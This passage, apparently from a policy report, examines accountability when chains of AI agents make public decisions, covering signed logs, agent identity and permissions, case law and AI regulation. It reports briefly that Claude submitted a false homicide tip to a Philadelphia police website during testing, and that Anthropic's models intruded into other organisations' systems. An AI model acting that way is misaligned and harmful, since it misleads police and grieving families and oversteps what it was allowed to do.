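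Later methods did considerably better. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) has the model propose a hidden cause for a suspicious action, specify a small correction, and predict what would have happened with that correction. On the same collection of failures, this method identified the right step in 47.5% of cases for automatically built systems and 29.3% for more complex, human-designed ones. These results are old for this field, and current models may well be more accurate. An agency should test current models on its own closed cases before letting their findings affect a contract or someone's job.

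The study by Zhang and colleagues suggests that finding a decisive step takes more than better record-keeping, which Reid and colleagues treat as the solution. The models in the study had the records and still usually chose the wrong step. Defining a decisive error also involves a choice. In the example with 240 entries, picking the earliest correctable error would always single out the intake agent and excuse the officer and every agent that could have caught the mistake later. That definition may be right for debugging, but a tribunal deciding who neglected a duty needs a different one.

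The volume of records adds to the difficulty. After missing one of the intrusions its models had made into other organisations' systems, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Anthropic controlled all of those records and could search them freely, while the benefits agency would have to ask three other organisations for theirs.

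### What a signed log proves

Investigators can combine records from several organisations only if they can trust that nobody has altered them. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared log in which each participant signs the record of what its own agents did.

To sign a record digitally, an organisation first uses software to reduce it to a short code, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters a single character. The organisation then signs the hash with a secret key, and anybody can check the signature with the matching public key. If each new entry also contains the hash of the one before, a deleted entry leaves a visible break. The organisation could still rebuild and re-sign its whole log, so it should regularly give its partners a copy of the latest hash.

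Records are easier to join when both sides sign each handoff. The intake agent signs its request to the health service, and the health service signs a receipt for the exact text. If the two later disagree about whether the request named the pain clinic, they can settle it by checking the receipt.

Reid and colleagues write that a signature proves only that the participant committed itself to the accuracy of the record, not that the recorded action happened.

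| Signed record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "All records searched", signed by the health service | The health service stands by the statement | Whether the search included the pain clinic |
| A request from intake, with a signed receipt | Both sides agree on what intake sent | Whether it matched the claimant's form |
| The officer's approval at 14:03 | Somebody used the officer's key | Whether she read the draft |
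| A log with no second search | The signed log contains no such entry | Whether the search never happened or nobody recorded it |

Signing is still useful because an organisation that has signed a false statement cannot easily change its account, and a forum can penalise it for the false record even if the original error was innocent. But if the penalties are heavy and the rules about what to record are vague, a supplier is safest recording very little. The agreement between the organisations therefore has to specify what each must record and how long it must keep those records, which should be longer than an appeal can take.

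A joined log also creates a privacy risk, because it puts a claimant's diagnosis, income and fraud score in one place. The organisations can reduce this risk by exchanging only the signed hashes and keeping the contents on their own systems until a forum needs them. The claimant or her adviser also needs a way to request the contents, since an agency that has made a mistake has little reason to look for it.

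### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office's Horizon scandal shows why it matters who can see a system's records. Horizon was accounting software, not AI, supplied by Fujitsu. From 1999 the Post Office introduced it in branches run by sub-postmasters, self-employed people whom it held liable for missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded payment and often prosecuted. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon, most of which the Post Office brought itself.

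Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times about unexplained losses. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. Castleton had committed himself to the disputed figures by signing the branch accounts, and in 2007 the High Court held that he therefore had to prove them wrong. He could not, and the costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

In December 2019 the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office*, a case brought by more than 500 sub-postmasters, that bugs in the Horizon software could and did cause false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch data remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and that some of these changes could appear in the records as the sub-postmaster's own. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, but the sub-postmasters' lawyers had to fight for access to it. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because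 of failures to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon, and in 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute.

Fujitsu could examine the software and the Post Office decided whom to prosecute, so identifiable organisations had control, and Matthias's gap does not fit this case well. Elish's account fits better, because the sub-postmasters were nearest to the failure and lost their savings, their reputations and in some cases their liberty. They had to answer for figures they could not investigate, while the organisations able to check those figures avoided effective scrutiny for years.

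A benefits agency could do something similar to claimants without prosecuting anyone. If it told the woman with the spinal injury to prove that the medical summary was incomplete, but didn't show her the list of clinics searched, she would be in much the same position as Castleton.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, an AI model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a website run for the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, including this one. Claude filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a case.

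The police and Anthropic agree on the main facts. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. That was 81 days after the event. The police then found the tip marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. So the tip apparently misled no investigator, though this was because of a spam filter, not any safeguard on Claude.

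The website's record survived, but it evidently did not lead the police to Anthropic. Anthropic made the connection itself, and attribution was then simple because one company had built the model, set the task and run the test. Attribution would have been much harder if an unknown person's agent had sent the tip, since no one would have had both the records and a reason to come forward.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four categories of unintended action. The tip fits one of them, in which a model submits a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic says the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. It withheld some details and the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are reasonable grounds, but without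 that information outsiders have to rely for much of the assessment on the company whose conduct is in question.

The case has Bovens's elements of an actor, an account and a judgement. The police stressed that unsolved cases involve grieving families and said that technology companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information. The consequences are less clear. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the affected agencies, said it was changing its training, and received much bad publicity. Fortune mentions no penalty. The police could criticise the company, but there is no sign that they could make it release its records or change its tests.

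### The school strike in Minab

The facts are much less settled in the gravest of the three cases. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled military system from Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of more than one every 90 seconds, although many people may have been reviewing targets at once.

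The available accounts point in different directions:

- Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.
- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).
- Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

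These statements could all be true. The software could have worked as designed on an old record that still listed a school as a military site, and a person could have made the final decision from a summary that left out the record's age. In that case, "the software was not at fault" and "a human decided" would both be accurate, but neither would explain why the children died. No published evidence establishes that this happened, and the errors may have been entirely human.

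The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public cannot check how old the intelligence was, who received the warnings, what Maven displayed, whether Claude contributed anything to it, or how much time the person who approved the strike had to review it. Some of this may be legitimately secret, but a closed forum, such as a court or a legislative committee with security clearance, could still examine the records and publish its judgement without the operational details. Until a forum independent of the chain of command does so, the fact that a human made the final decision identifies at most the last person involved.

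## Delegated authority and the identity of agents

Human approval of a decision counts for little if the person had no authority to give it, and the same is true of the actions each agent took earlier in the chain. When the benefits agency's intake agent requests a medical record, the health service has to establish which agent is asking, for whom it acts, and what it may do. The health service has to check each of these separately, because the agent may really be the intake agent but be asking about someone who never made a claim, or it may be acting on a genuine claim without permission to see the claimant's psychiatric notes.

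What an agent "may do" is also ambiguous. Technical permission means that the software lets an action through, while legal power means that the law gives the action effect. An administrator could give the drafting agent the password for the letter service in a minute, and refusals would start going out, but the agent would have no more legal power to refuse a benefit than the printer has. An officer with a locked account has the opposite problem, because she keeps her legal power but cannot use it. Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, advised British government lawyers that a public body should begin by asking whether it has the legal power to decide in this way at all. (Lord Sales is a justice of the UK Supreme Court.)

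### Can software exercise a minister's powers?

British statutes often give ministers powers that they could not exercise personally in every case. The Carltona principle, named after a 1943 Court of Appeal case, allows responsible officials in a minister's department to exercise those powers instead. Illingworth explains in *Medieval institutions and god-like technology* that this is not strictly delegation. The official acts as the minister's alter ego, so the decision is legally the minister's own. Administrative Law Matters' *Personal Ministerial Powers, Delegation and Soft Law* notes that the principle also applies in Australia and Canada, although a statute can require the minister to act personally.

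Suppose the law behind the disability benefit gives the minister the power to award or refuse it. Under the Carltona principle, an officer can then sign the decision for the minister. If the agency removed the officer and let the drafting agent issue decisions itself, it would need the principle to cover software too.

The best argument for this is practical necessity. The court in Carltona reasoned that ministers had so many functions that public business would stop if officials could not perform them, and a department with more claims than staff could make the same argument today. The minister would remain responsible, answering for the software as she now answers for her officials. Sales mentions other benefits of automation that support this case. Software can apply a rule more consistently than many caseworkers can, and a well-designed system leaves a good record for reviewers.

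But necessity shows only that the minister needs help, not that the help must come from software, and an agency that had dismissed its caseworkers would have created the necessity itself. The courts have also tied the principle to people. In *Oladehinde*, a deportation case, Lord Griffiths said that the decision-maker must be a person of suitable seniority for whom the Home Secretary accepts responsibility, and a software agent has no seniority. Illingworth adds that opaque software makes it hard to give reasons or rule out bias, and doubts that a minister could lawfully hand decisions to a machine without first being satisfied that those decisions were explicable, fair and unbiased. A good assurance case could supply some of the evidence the minister would need.

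The seriousness of a decision may also affect who can make it. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Gerry Adams's internment in 1973 had been unlawful because the Secretary of State had not personally approved the order. Lord Kerr's provisional view was that courts should consider the seriousness of a power's consequences when deciding who may exercise it. Losing an income is less serious than losing one's liberty, but it is serious enough to make it doubtful that software can take an official's place.

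Sales warns that nobody can assume Carltona extends to automated systems, or that a statutory right to delegate to a person includes a right to delegate to a machine. An agency that relied on the principle to issue refusals without an officer would risk the validity of 120,000 decisions a year. Even if the principle did extend to automated systems, it covers a minister's own department, so it would not obviously help with the contractor's fraud-scoring agent. Marion Oswald, whom Zerilli quotes, warns that staff who rely unthinkingly on an externally run algorithm could be delegating the decision illegally.

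An officer's signature does not necessarily make an automated decision lawful. Sales thinks automated help could be lawful if the human decision-maker exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the result, and considered all the relevant data. An officer with three minutes per claim may have the authority and competence, but she would struggle to show that she exercised meaningful oversight and considered all the relevant data.

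### The letter nobody had read

The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) raised the possibility that an official letter might not express a decision. In November 2014 Mr Pintarich owed the tax office $1,156,787.72, of which about $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. A tax officer discussed payment with both men, then keyed some details into a template that generated a letter. According to the letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, including interest.

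Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him that it had issued the letter in error and that he still owed most of the interest. The officer had meant to agree only to a payment date while the office considered the interest separately. He had not read the letter before it went out and could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into it.

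All three appeal judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would settle the whole debt. Two nevertheless ruled for the tax office. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, so nobody had made the decision that the letter expressed.

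Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the letter arose from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. He thought an agency should not be able to disown an official letter because of what was in an officer's mind, particularly as software takes over more of the work. He also pointed out that the law sometimes allows an agency to remake a decision that was invalid because of a legal error, though the tax office had chosen not to argue this. An agency may therefore be able to correct a mistake without denying that it made a decision.

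Kerr's approach is better for automated government because the recipient sees only the letter, not the officer's thoughts. Suppose the benefits agency's software sent the claimant an award that no officer had considered, and she signed a lease relying on it. Under the majority's test, the agency could argue that it had never made an award. If the letter were a refusal, she might find that she had no decision to appeal and that her claim was still pending.

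The majority thought such situations would be rare, and accepted that its general account of a decision might not suit every legal issue. The ruling therefore does not make every automated decision void. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018), so the majority's ruling stood.

### Statutes that let computers decide

Parliament can avoid the problem by providing that a computer's output counts as the agency's decision. Kerr cited an Australian law on business names that already did this. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026) reports that Australian statutes contained 46 provisions for decisions by computer as of 2024, introduced one by one without consistent safeguards. The Migration Act, for example, lets the minister arrange for computer programs to be used "under the Minister's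 control". That condition would be hard to meet in the benefit claim, where the contractor controls the fraud model.

A 2026 bill on Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, as introduced, went further and let the scheme's chief executive use computer programs even for decisions involving discretion, an evaluative judgement or a state of mind. In effect, the law would have supplied the mental element missing in Pintarich. Brennan and colleagues objected that judging a person's needs is very different from checking whether a name appears in a database. They recommended that software generally not exercise discretion unless the result clearly benefits the person affected.

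The House of Representatives then added a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Australian Government's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Seven days' notice is enough for people to read about a system but leaves them very little time to challenge it before it starts. The amended bill became law on 20 August, though PWDA's *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next* (2026) says most of its changes will not take effect immediately.

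Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions, although the Robodebt Royal Commission had asked the government to consider one. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) proposed one in September. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own framework, according to an article on Chaney's website (2026).

From 10 December 2026, a narrower reform will require organisations to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions with significant effects. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* says this may apply even if a person makes the final decision, so the requirement could cover a fraud score that only informs an officer's decision. But disclosing a system does not give an agency the legal power to use it, so an accurate privacy policy could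 still describe an unlawful system.

### One request for a medical record

Once the law has settled who may decide, engineers can limit what each agent can do. Suppose a claimant authorises a benefits agency to read records about her spinal injury from any hospital or clinic, for this claim only, for 30 days. Her AI assistant fills in the authorisation, but she confirms it with her own login, since the agency cannot tell whether the assistant has understood her wishes.

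The agency may have 50 copies of its intake agent running at once. Each copy needs its own identity, linked to its software version and the claim it is handling, and its own secret key for signing requests. If all 50 shared one account, the health service could not tell which copy had made a suspicious request, and would have to block all of them to stop it.

The agent's identity also has to be traceable to a named person. The agency's register might list the head of claims intake as the owner, with a deputy for when she is away. If the agent starts requesting hundreds of unrelated records on a Sunday, the health service can ring someone with the power to stop it.

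Identity checks are worth having because they help the health service block the right agent and contact its owner, but they do not show that an agent is behaving well. A registered agent can request the wrong patient's record, and a thief who copies its key can impersonate it. The health service therefore also has to check the contents of each request.

Permissions should narrow each time one party passes a task to another:

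| Who receives the permission | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Benefits agency | Reading records about the spinal injury from any provider, for this claim, for 30 days |
| Intake agent | Requesting those records today, without opening them |
| Medical-evidence agent | Reading the records and returning a summary to the agency |
| Search helper started by that agent | Reading the pain clinic's letters for ten minutes |

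The health service's agent handles many claimants, so its own account can probably open far more records than this request allows. If it used that wide access for everyone who asked, an outsider with a narrow permission could get it to fetch almost anything. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. To prevent it, the health service should allow only what falls within all the relevant limits:

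allowed = what the claimant authorised ∩ what the agency requested ∩ what the health service permits

The symbol ∩ means the overlap. If the claimant authorised spinal records and the agency requested her whole file, the agent could read only the spinal records.

Permissions can also be too narrow. If the request named only the hospital, the search helper could not open the pain clinic's letters, and a sensible privacy rule would contribute to a wrongful refusal. The helper should report that it had no permission to search the clinic's records, instead of leaving a blank. The agency can then ask the claimant for wider permission, which no agent should be able to grant itself.

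#### Stopping a task halfway

Suppose a helper agent receives permission at 10:00 to open a claimant's letters from a clinic, and the claimant withdraws her authorisation at 10:05. If the clinic's system checked only at 10:00, it would still release the letters at 10:07, so it needs to check again just before releasing them. Checking before every trivial step would slow the work down, but opening a record, sending it to another organisation and issuing a decision are serious enough to justify a check.

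How quickly a withdrawal of authority takes effect depends on how the helper's authority is checked. If the helper carries a digital pass that is valid until evening and nobody checks it against a live register, the withdrawal has no effect until the pass expires. A ten-minute pass limits the delay to ten minutes. Checking a live register makes the withdrawal immediate, but agents would have to stop whenever the register failed. An hour's failure would hold up about 200 of the 1,600 claims the agency handles in an eight-hour working day.

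Withdrawing authority does not retrieve information that an agent has already passed on. If the summary had reached the agency at 10:04, the agency would have to find every copy and work out whether the law required it to delete them.

Shutting down the medical-evidence agent must also stop the helper. The stop signal that Reid and colleagues recommend can get lost, so it is safer to make the helper's pass depend on the medical-evidence agent's pass. Cancelling that pass then makes the helper fail its next check. This requires a record of which agent started which, and every organisation in the chain has to honour the cancellation.

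### What Estonia has and what it plans

Estonia wants to build arrangements like these for a whole country. On 17 June 2026 a government advisory board agreed to develop digital identities for AI agents, or "AI ID codes", and the prime minister backed the proposal. According to the Estonian government, a person could specify that an agent may only view data, prepare a document or make payments up to a set limit. At present, people may have to give an assistant access to everything instead.

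Estonia plans to introduce ID codes for autonomous AI agents, but the codes do not exist yet. The headline of Desmarais's article, *Estonia creates AI ‘ID Codes’ to govern autonomous agents*, suggests they do, but the article describes a future launch. Estonia already has electronic identity for people, a secure data exchange between organisations called X-tee, and a system called Pääsuke that helps services check who may represent whom. These systems are a useful start, but they do not settle how software may act for someone.

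Aruait, a separate project at RIA, runs from May 2026 to April 2028 with a budget of €1 million. It concerns how a public body verifies an agent's authority, while the identity codes cover how a person grants it. In the benefit claim, the claimant might use the codes to let her assistant prepare a form but not submit it. Aruait would help the intake agent check for that limit before accepting the form.

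The project plans to choose one public service and test the whole process, including cooperation between agents, permission checks and evidence of what each agent did. It will also examine where a person must approve or sign something. RIA treats reading information, taking an action and giving approval as separate activities, so permission for one should not imply permission for another. Its principles require responsible people or organisations, limited permissions and the ability to withdraw them, but do not mention shutting down sub-agents. As of 21 October 2026, RIA had not announced a date for its market consultation. The detailed design still depended on analysis and testing, so Aruait is not yet evidence that such a system works.

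A national identity system for agents could also become a surveillance system. Global Government Forum's *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities* (2026) describes the codes as a way for the government to trace what agents do for people. If the claimant's assistant used one code everywhere, a central record could show that she had looked up disability benefits, contacted a debt adviser and asked about divorce before she had applied for anything. RIA's principles limit the use of data to what is necessary and permitted. Applying them could mean using a different code for each service, with each organisation keeping its own records and releasing them only for a specific investigation. This would make it harder to trace a fault across several organisations, but that is an acceptable drawback if it avoids a central record of everyone's activities.

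Technology companies may also adopt incompatible standards. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps in the infrastructure that controls depend on. RIA warns that public services could become fragmented or dependent on foreign proprietary systems. An Estonian standard would help only if other countries and the main providers of assistants adopted it.

Translating permissions between standards could remove important limits. Suppose the intake agent's permission is "read for this claim only", but the health service's system recognises only "read". If the system ignores the rest, the agency gains access for purposes that the claimant never approved. The health service should reject any permission with a limit that its system cannot interpret. It should also have someone available to handle the request by hand, so that the claimant doesn't lose her benefit because the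 two systems are incompatible.

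## Law, official guidance and procurement

A claimant who loses her benefit because systems are incompatible is in a stronger position if somebody has broken a rule. But most rules about automation apply to a single AI system or decision, and none of the main instruments in the EU, the US, the UK and Canada covers a whole chain of agents belonging to different organisations.

| Instrument | What it governs | Status in December 2026 |
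|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Each AI system, according to its intended purpose | In force, but the high-risk duties for benefits systems start on 2 December 2027 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Each use of AI by a federal agency | Agencies had until April 2026 to comply |
| UK data protection law, as amended in 2025 | Each significant decision about a person | The new rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026 |
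| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Each system that makes or supports an administrative decision | In place since 2019; the government revised it in June 2025 |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The provider, usually the developer, must manage risks, check the quality of the data, build in logging and human oversight, and show before release that the system meets the requirements. A public body that uses the system must assess its effect on claimants' fundamental rights before first use, assign competent people to oversee it, and tell claimants that the system helps make decisions about them. The body must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which may not be long enough to cover an appeal.

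Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider gives it. The agent that drafts benefit decisions is clearly high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but not if they profile people, so the fraud-scoring agent is probably high-risk too. The health service could argue that its agent only summarises records and is not meant to assess eligibility. If this argument succeeded, the strictest duties would not apply to the agent that left out the pain clinic, even though its omission led to the refusal.

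Article 25 of the Act comes closest to governing a chain. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a component, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, made breaches of this duty punishable by fines, which for most companies can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 25 suits a developer that supplies the language model inside the fraud-scoring agent, but it fits the health service poorly because the health service sends the agency evidence and does not supply a part of the agency's system.

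The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III to the Act, including benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it has since updated.

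A system already in use when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits agency that launched its agents in November 2027 could therefore decide about 1.1 million claims before the duties applied. Replacing the language model might count as a significant change and end the exemption early, which would give the agency a reason to keep an outdated model.

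Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the opposite criticism of the Omnibus. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU used changes that were "more cosmetic than real" to gain time.

Some of the amendments do matter for public decisions. Organisations that use high-risk systems may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This would help a benefits agency whose files do not show which claimants belong to groups at risk. The Omnibus also makes the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor of many systems whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office might therefore supervise the claimant's assistant while a national authority supervised the fraud-scoring agent, with neither examining how the two systems interact.

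### Executive rules in the US and Canada

The White House (2025) issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI and M-25-22 on buying it. M-25-21 calls AI "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services. It presumes that AI that decides benefit claims or detects benefit fraud is high-impact. A system can be high-impact even if a person oversees it.

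An agency must test high-impact AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and the person who accepts the risk must sign it. If a supplier will not reveal how its model works, the agency must still test the model from outside, for example by giving it cases and examining the results. An agency that does not follow these practices must stop using the AI.

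The "principal basis" test is hard to apply to a chain of agents. The drafting agent would meet it, but the agency could argue that the agent that wrote the medical summary does not, because the summary was only one input among several. The agency could then test the drafting agent thoroughly on summaries that the agency had never checked against the hospital records. The memorandum does not require agencies to assess each agent separately, and an agency could treat all five as a single use of AI.

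Officials have considerable discretion over how strictly the rules apply. The White House memorandum M-25-21 presumes that AI used in federal hiring is high-impact, but Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, reports that the government's personnel agency advised in August 2026 that tools supporting applicant evaluation probably fall outside that category. M-25-21 also allows an agency's chief AI officer to waive a requirement for a specific system after a written risk assessment, and generally requires the agency to publish a summary. Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, reports that the Department of Homeland Security now lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in its own directive, including bans on particular uses. Claimants generally cannot sue to enforce a White House memorandum, so its effect depends heavily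 on how officials interpret it.

Canada's directive is also a set of instructions to departments. They must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, which places a system on one of four levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The directive covers systems that assist an official as well as those that replace one, so it could apply to several agents in the benefit claim. It also requires departments that buy proprietary software to keep the right to access and test it for an audit, investigation or court case. The benefits agency would need this right to examine the contractor's fraud model.

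M-25-21 excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and the EU AI Act is understood to exclude simple software of this kind too, so neither would have covered Robodebt's averaging rule. Canada's directive does cover rule-based systems, and so does data protection law, which applies to automated decisions whatever the technology.

### UK rules on automated decisions

Before the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, UK law restricted significant decisions based solely on automated processing to limited cases. Organisations can now make such decisions more freely if they provide safeguards. They must tell the person affected about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

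A stricter rule still applies to sensitive data, including health data. A disability benefits agency would need either the claimant's explicit consent or, in practice, both legal authority for the automated decision and a substantial public interest in using the data. Consent would be a weak basis, because someone who needs the money is hardly free to refuse.

All these rules apply only if the decision had no "meaningful human involvement". An officer who merely approves drafts would probably not count as meaningfully involved. If she reviews each case properly, the special safeguards do not apply, even though the four agents before her may have shaped everything she read. The UK test therefore focuses on the final step in the process, whereas the EU's highest court has been willing to consider the step before it.

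### When a score is itself a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank information about a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated their credit score, the company gave only a general outline and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The court reasoned that otherwise SCHUFA would escape the rules on automated decisions, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

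EU data protection law allows decisions of this kind only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the SCHUFA ruling applied to the contractor's fraud score, the score would probably need its own statutory basis, regardless of who signed the refusal.

Under the agency's policy, a high score leads to further checks and is never a ground for refusal. A court would look at what happens in practice. Suppose the contractor flags 8,000 claims a year and the agency refuses 7,600 of them (95%), compared with 30% of all claims. The agency might be relying heavily on the score, or the score might be accurate. The agency could find out by hiding the flag from the drafting agent and the officers in a random half of the flagged cases. If the agency then refused only 40% of these, the flag would be causing most of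 the refusals among flagged claims.

The agency could not avoid the ruling by calling the contractor a mere supplier. The duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. If the contractor only processes data on the agency's instructions, the agency is the controller and is responsible for the score. If the contractor makes those choices, it may be a controller too.

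It is less clear whether the ruling covers the medical summary, because the SCHUFA case concerned a prediction about a person's future behaviour and a summary describes past treatment. But the drafting agent may depend on the summary even more than on the score, and the agency is equally unable to explain what the summary left out. The court's reasoning supports extending the rule to summaries, though the court did not decide that question. UK courts may take account of the ruling but do not have to follow it.

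### What counts as an explanation

In the second case, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the EU court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her result. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough if an ordinary person could not understand it. It might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result.

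For the benefit claim, a good explanation of the fraud score might read: "Your score was 71, and we check claims above 60. A seven-month gap in treatment added 25 points." The claimant would see the error at once, because she attended the pain clinic throughout those months. Without the gap, her score would have been 46. This explanation would be much more useful to her than the contractor's source code.

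The court held that a company cannot withhold information just by calling it a trade secret. The contractor must give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The risk that explanations will help fraudsters is a more serious concern, since someone who knows that treatment gaps raise suspicion could invent appointments. EU countries can restrict the right by law to protect social security, but the restriction must be necessary and proportionate. The agency can also reduce the risk by checking appointments with the clinic.

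The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision. This right formally applied from August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A claimant may therefore be unable to rely on the right before then.

### What a claimant can demand

| | Notice | Reasons | Human review | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | That an automated decision is taking place | The logic behind her own result | Human intervention, or safeguards in the law that allows the decision | A complaint, a court case and compensation |
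| UK | Information about the decision | Meaningful information about the logic, on request | Human intervention | A complaint, a court case and compensation |
| US (M-25-21) | Not among the minimum practices | Not among the minimum practices | Timely review, when appropriate | A chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Canada (directive) | Before the decision | An explanation afterwards | A human final decision at the two highest levels | Information about how to challenge the decision |

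The EU and UK rows describe the rules for solely automated decisions. In all four places, ordinary benefits law also provides for notices, reasons and appeals, and is often more useful. A data protection authority can order an organisation to explain a score, but it usually cannot award a disability benefit, whereas an appeal tribunal can.

The rights are also harder to use when several organisations are involved. The claimant might have to ask the health service for her records, the contractor for an explanation of the score and the agency for its reasons, with a different deadline for each. Replies that arrived after the time limit for an appeal would be of little use. The agency could spare her this by collecting the explanations itself and sending them with the refusal.

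Explanations also depend on records. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports US National Archives advice that AI use for "personal convenience" is exempt from record-keeping rules. The exemption is reasonable for correcting the grammar of an email. But if an officer asked a chatbot whether "stable" meant that a patient could work, and treated the exchange as a convenience, the agency might lose the best evidence of why she signed the refusal.

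### What public registers leave out

A claimant has to know that a system exists before she can ask about it. In November 2025 the Canadian government published a register of AI systems across its departments. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, combining counts with a close reading of the descriptions.

They found that 86% of the systems were for internal use and that 21.4% used personal information. For another 24.4%, the type of data was not specified. Only 42 organisations appeared in the register, although the government has more than 200 departments and agencies. Some of the others may have no AI to report, but this cannot be confirmed from the register.

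The larger omissions concern how people use the systems. Entries rarely described how staff learn to interpret the results or recognise failures. Many had no information about uncertainty, even for systems that classify or summarise, where errors are likely. Some listed connections with other databases and workflows but not the new procedures for handing over and reviewing work. An entry for a tool that checks identity documents described it as working "when certain criteria are met", which gives an applicant very little information about when it fails.

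Das and colleagues conclude that registers like this risk offering visibility without a way to contest decisions. The study shows only what the entries omit, and a department might train its staff well without mentioning it. The researchers also relied on their own interpretation to code the entries and did not calculate how consistently different people would have coded them.

A register that lists each system separately reveals especially little about a chain of agents. The benefits agency's two agents might have one entry each, and the contractor's agent might have a third. The health service's agent might appear in a different government's register, and the claimant's assistant might not be registered at all. A reader could read every entry without learning that the agents work on the same claim. The government could add an entry for the benefit decision, listing each agent involved,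 who runs it, what it passes on and how to challenge the result.

Providers that consider a listed system exempt from the high-risk rules must still enter it in the EU register, but after the Omnibus they no longer have to publish a summary of their grounds. If the health service's supplier claimed the exemption for preparatory work, outsiders could see which exemption it had used but not why it thought it qualified.

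### Official guidance in 2026

Several publications in 2026 gave advice on AI agents without creating legal duties. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in January, advises organisations that deploy agents to limit an agent's risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. The cybersecurity agencies of the "Five Eyes" countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) focus on security and recommend introducing agents gradually, starting with low-risk tasks and giving them little access. Both publications are useful to the benefits agency, but they mainly concern agents that an organisation can control.

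A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents:

- design: least privilege, traceable identity and auditability
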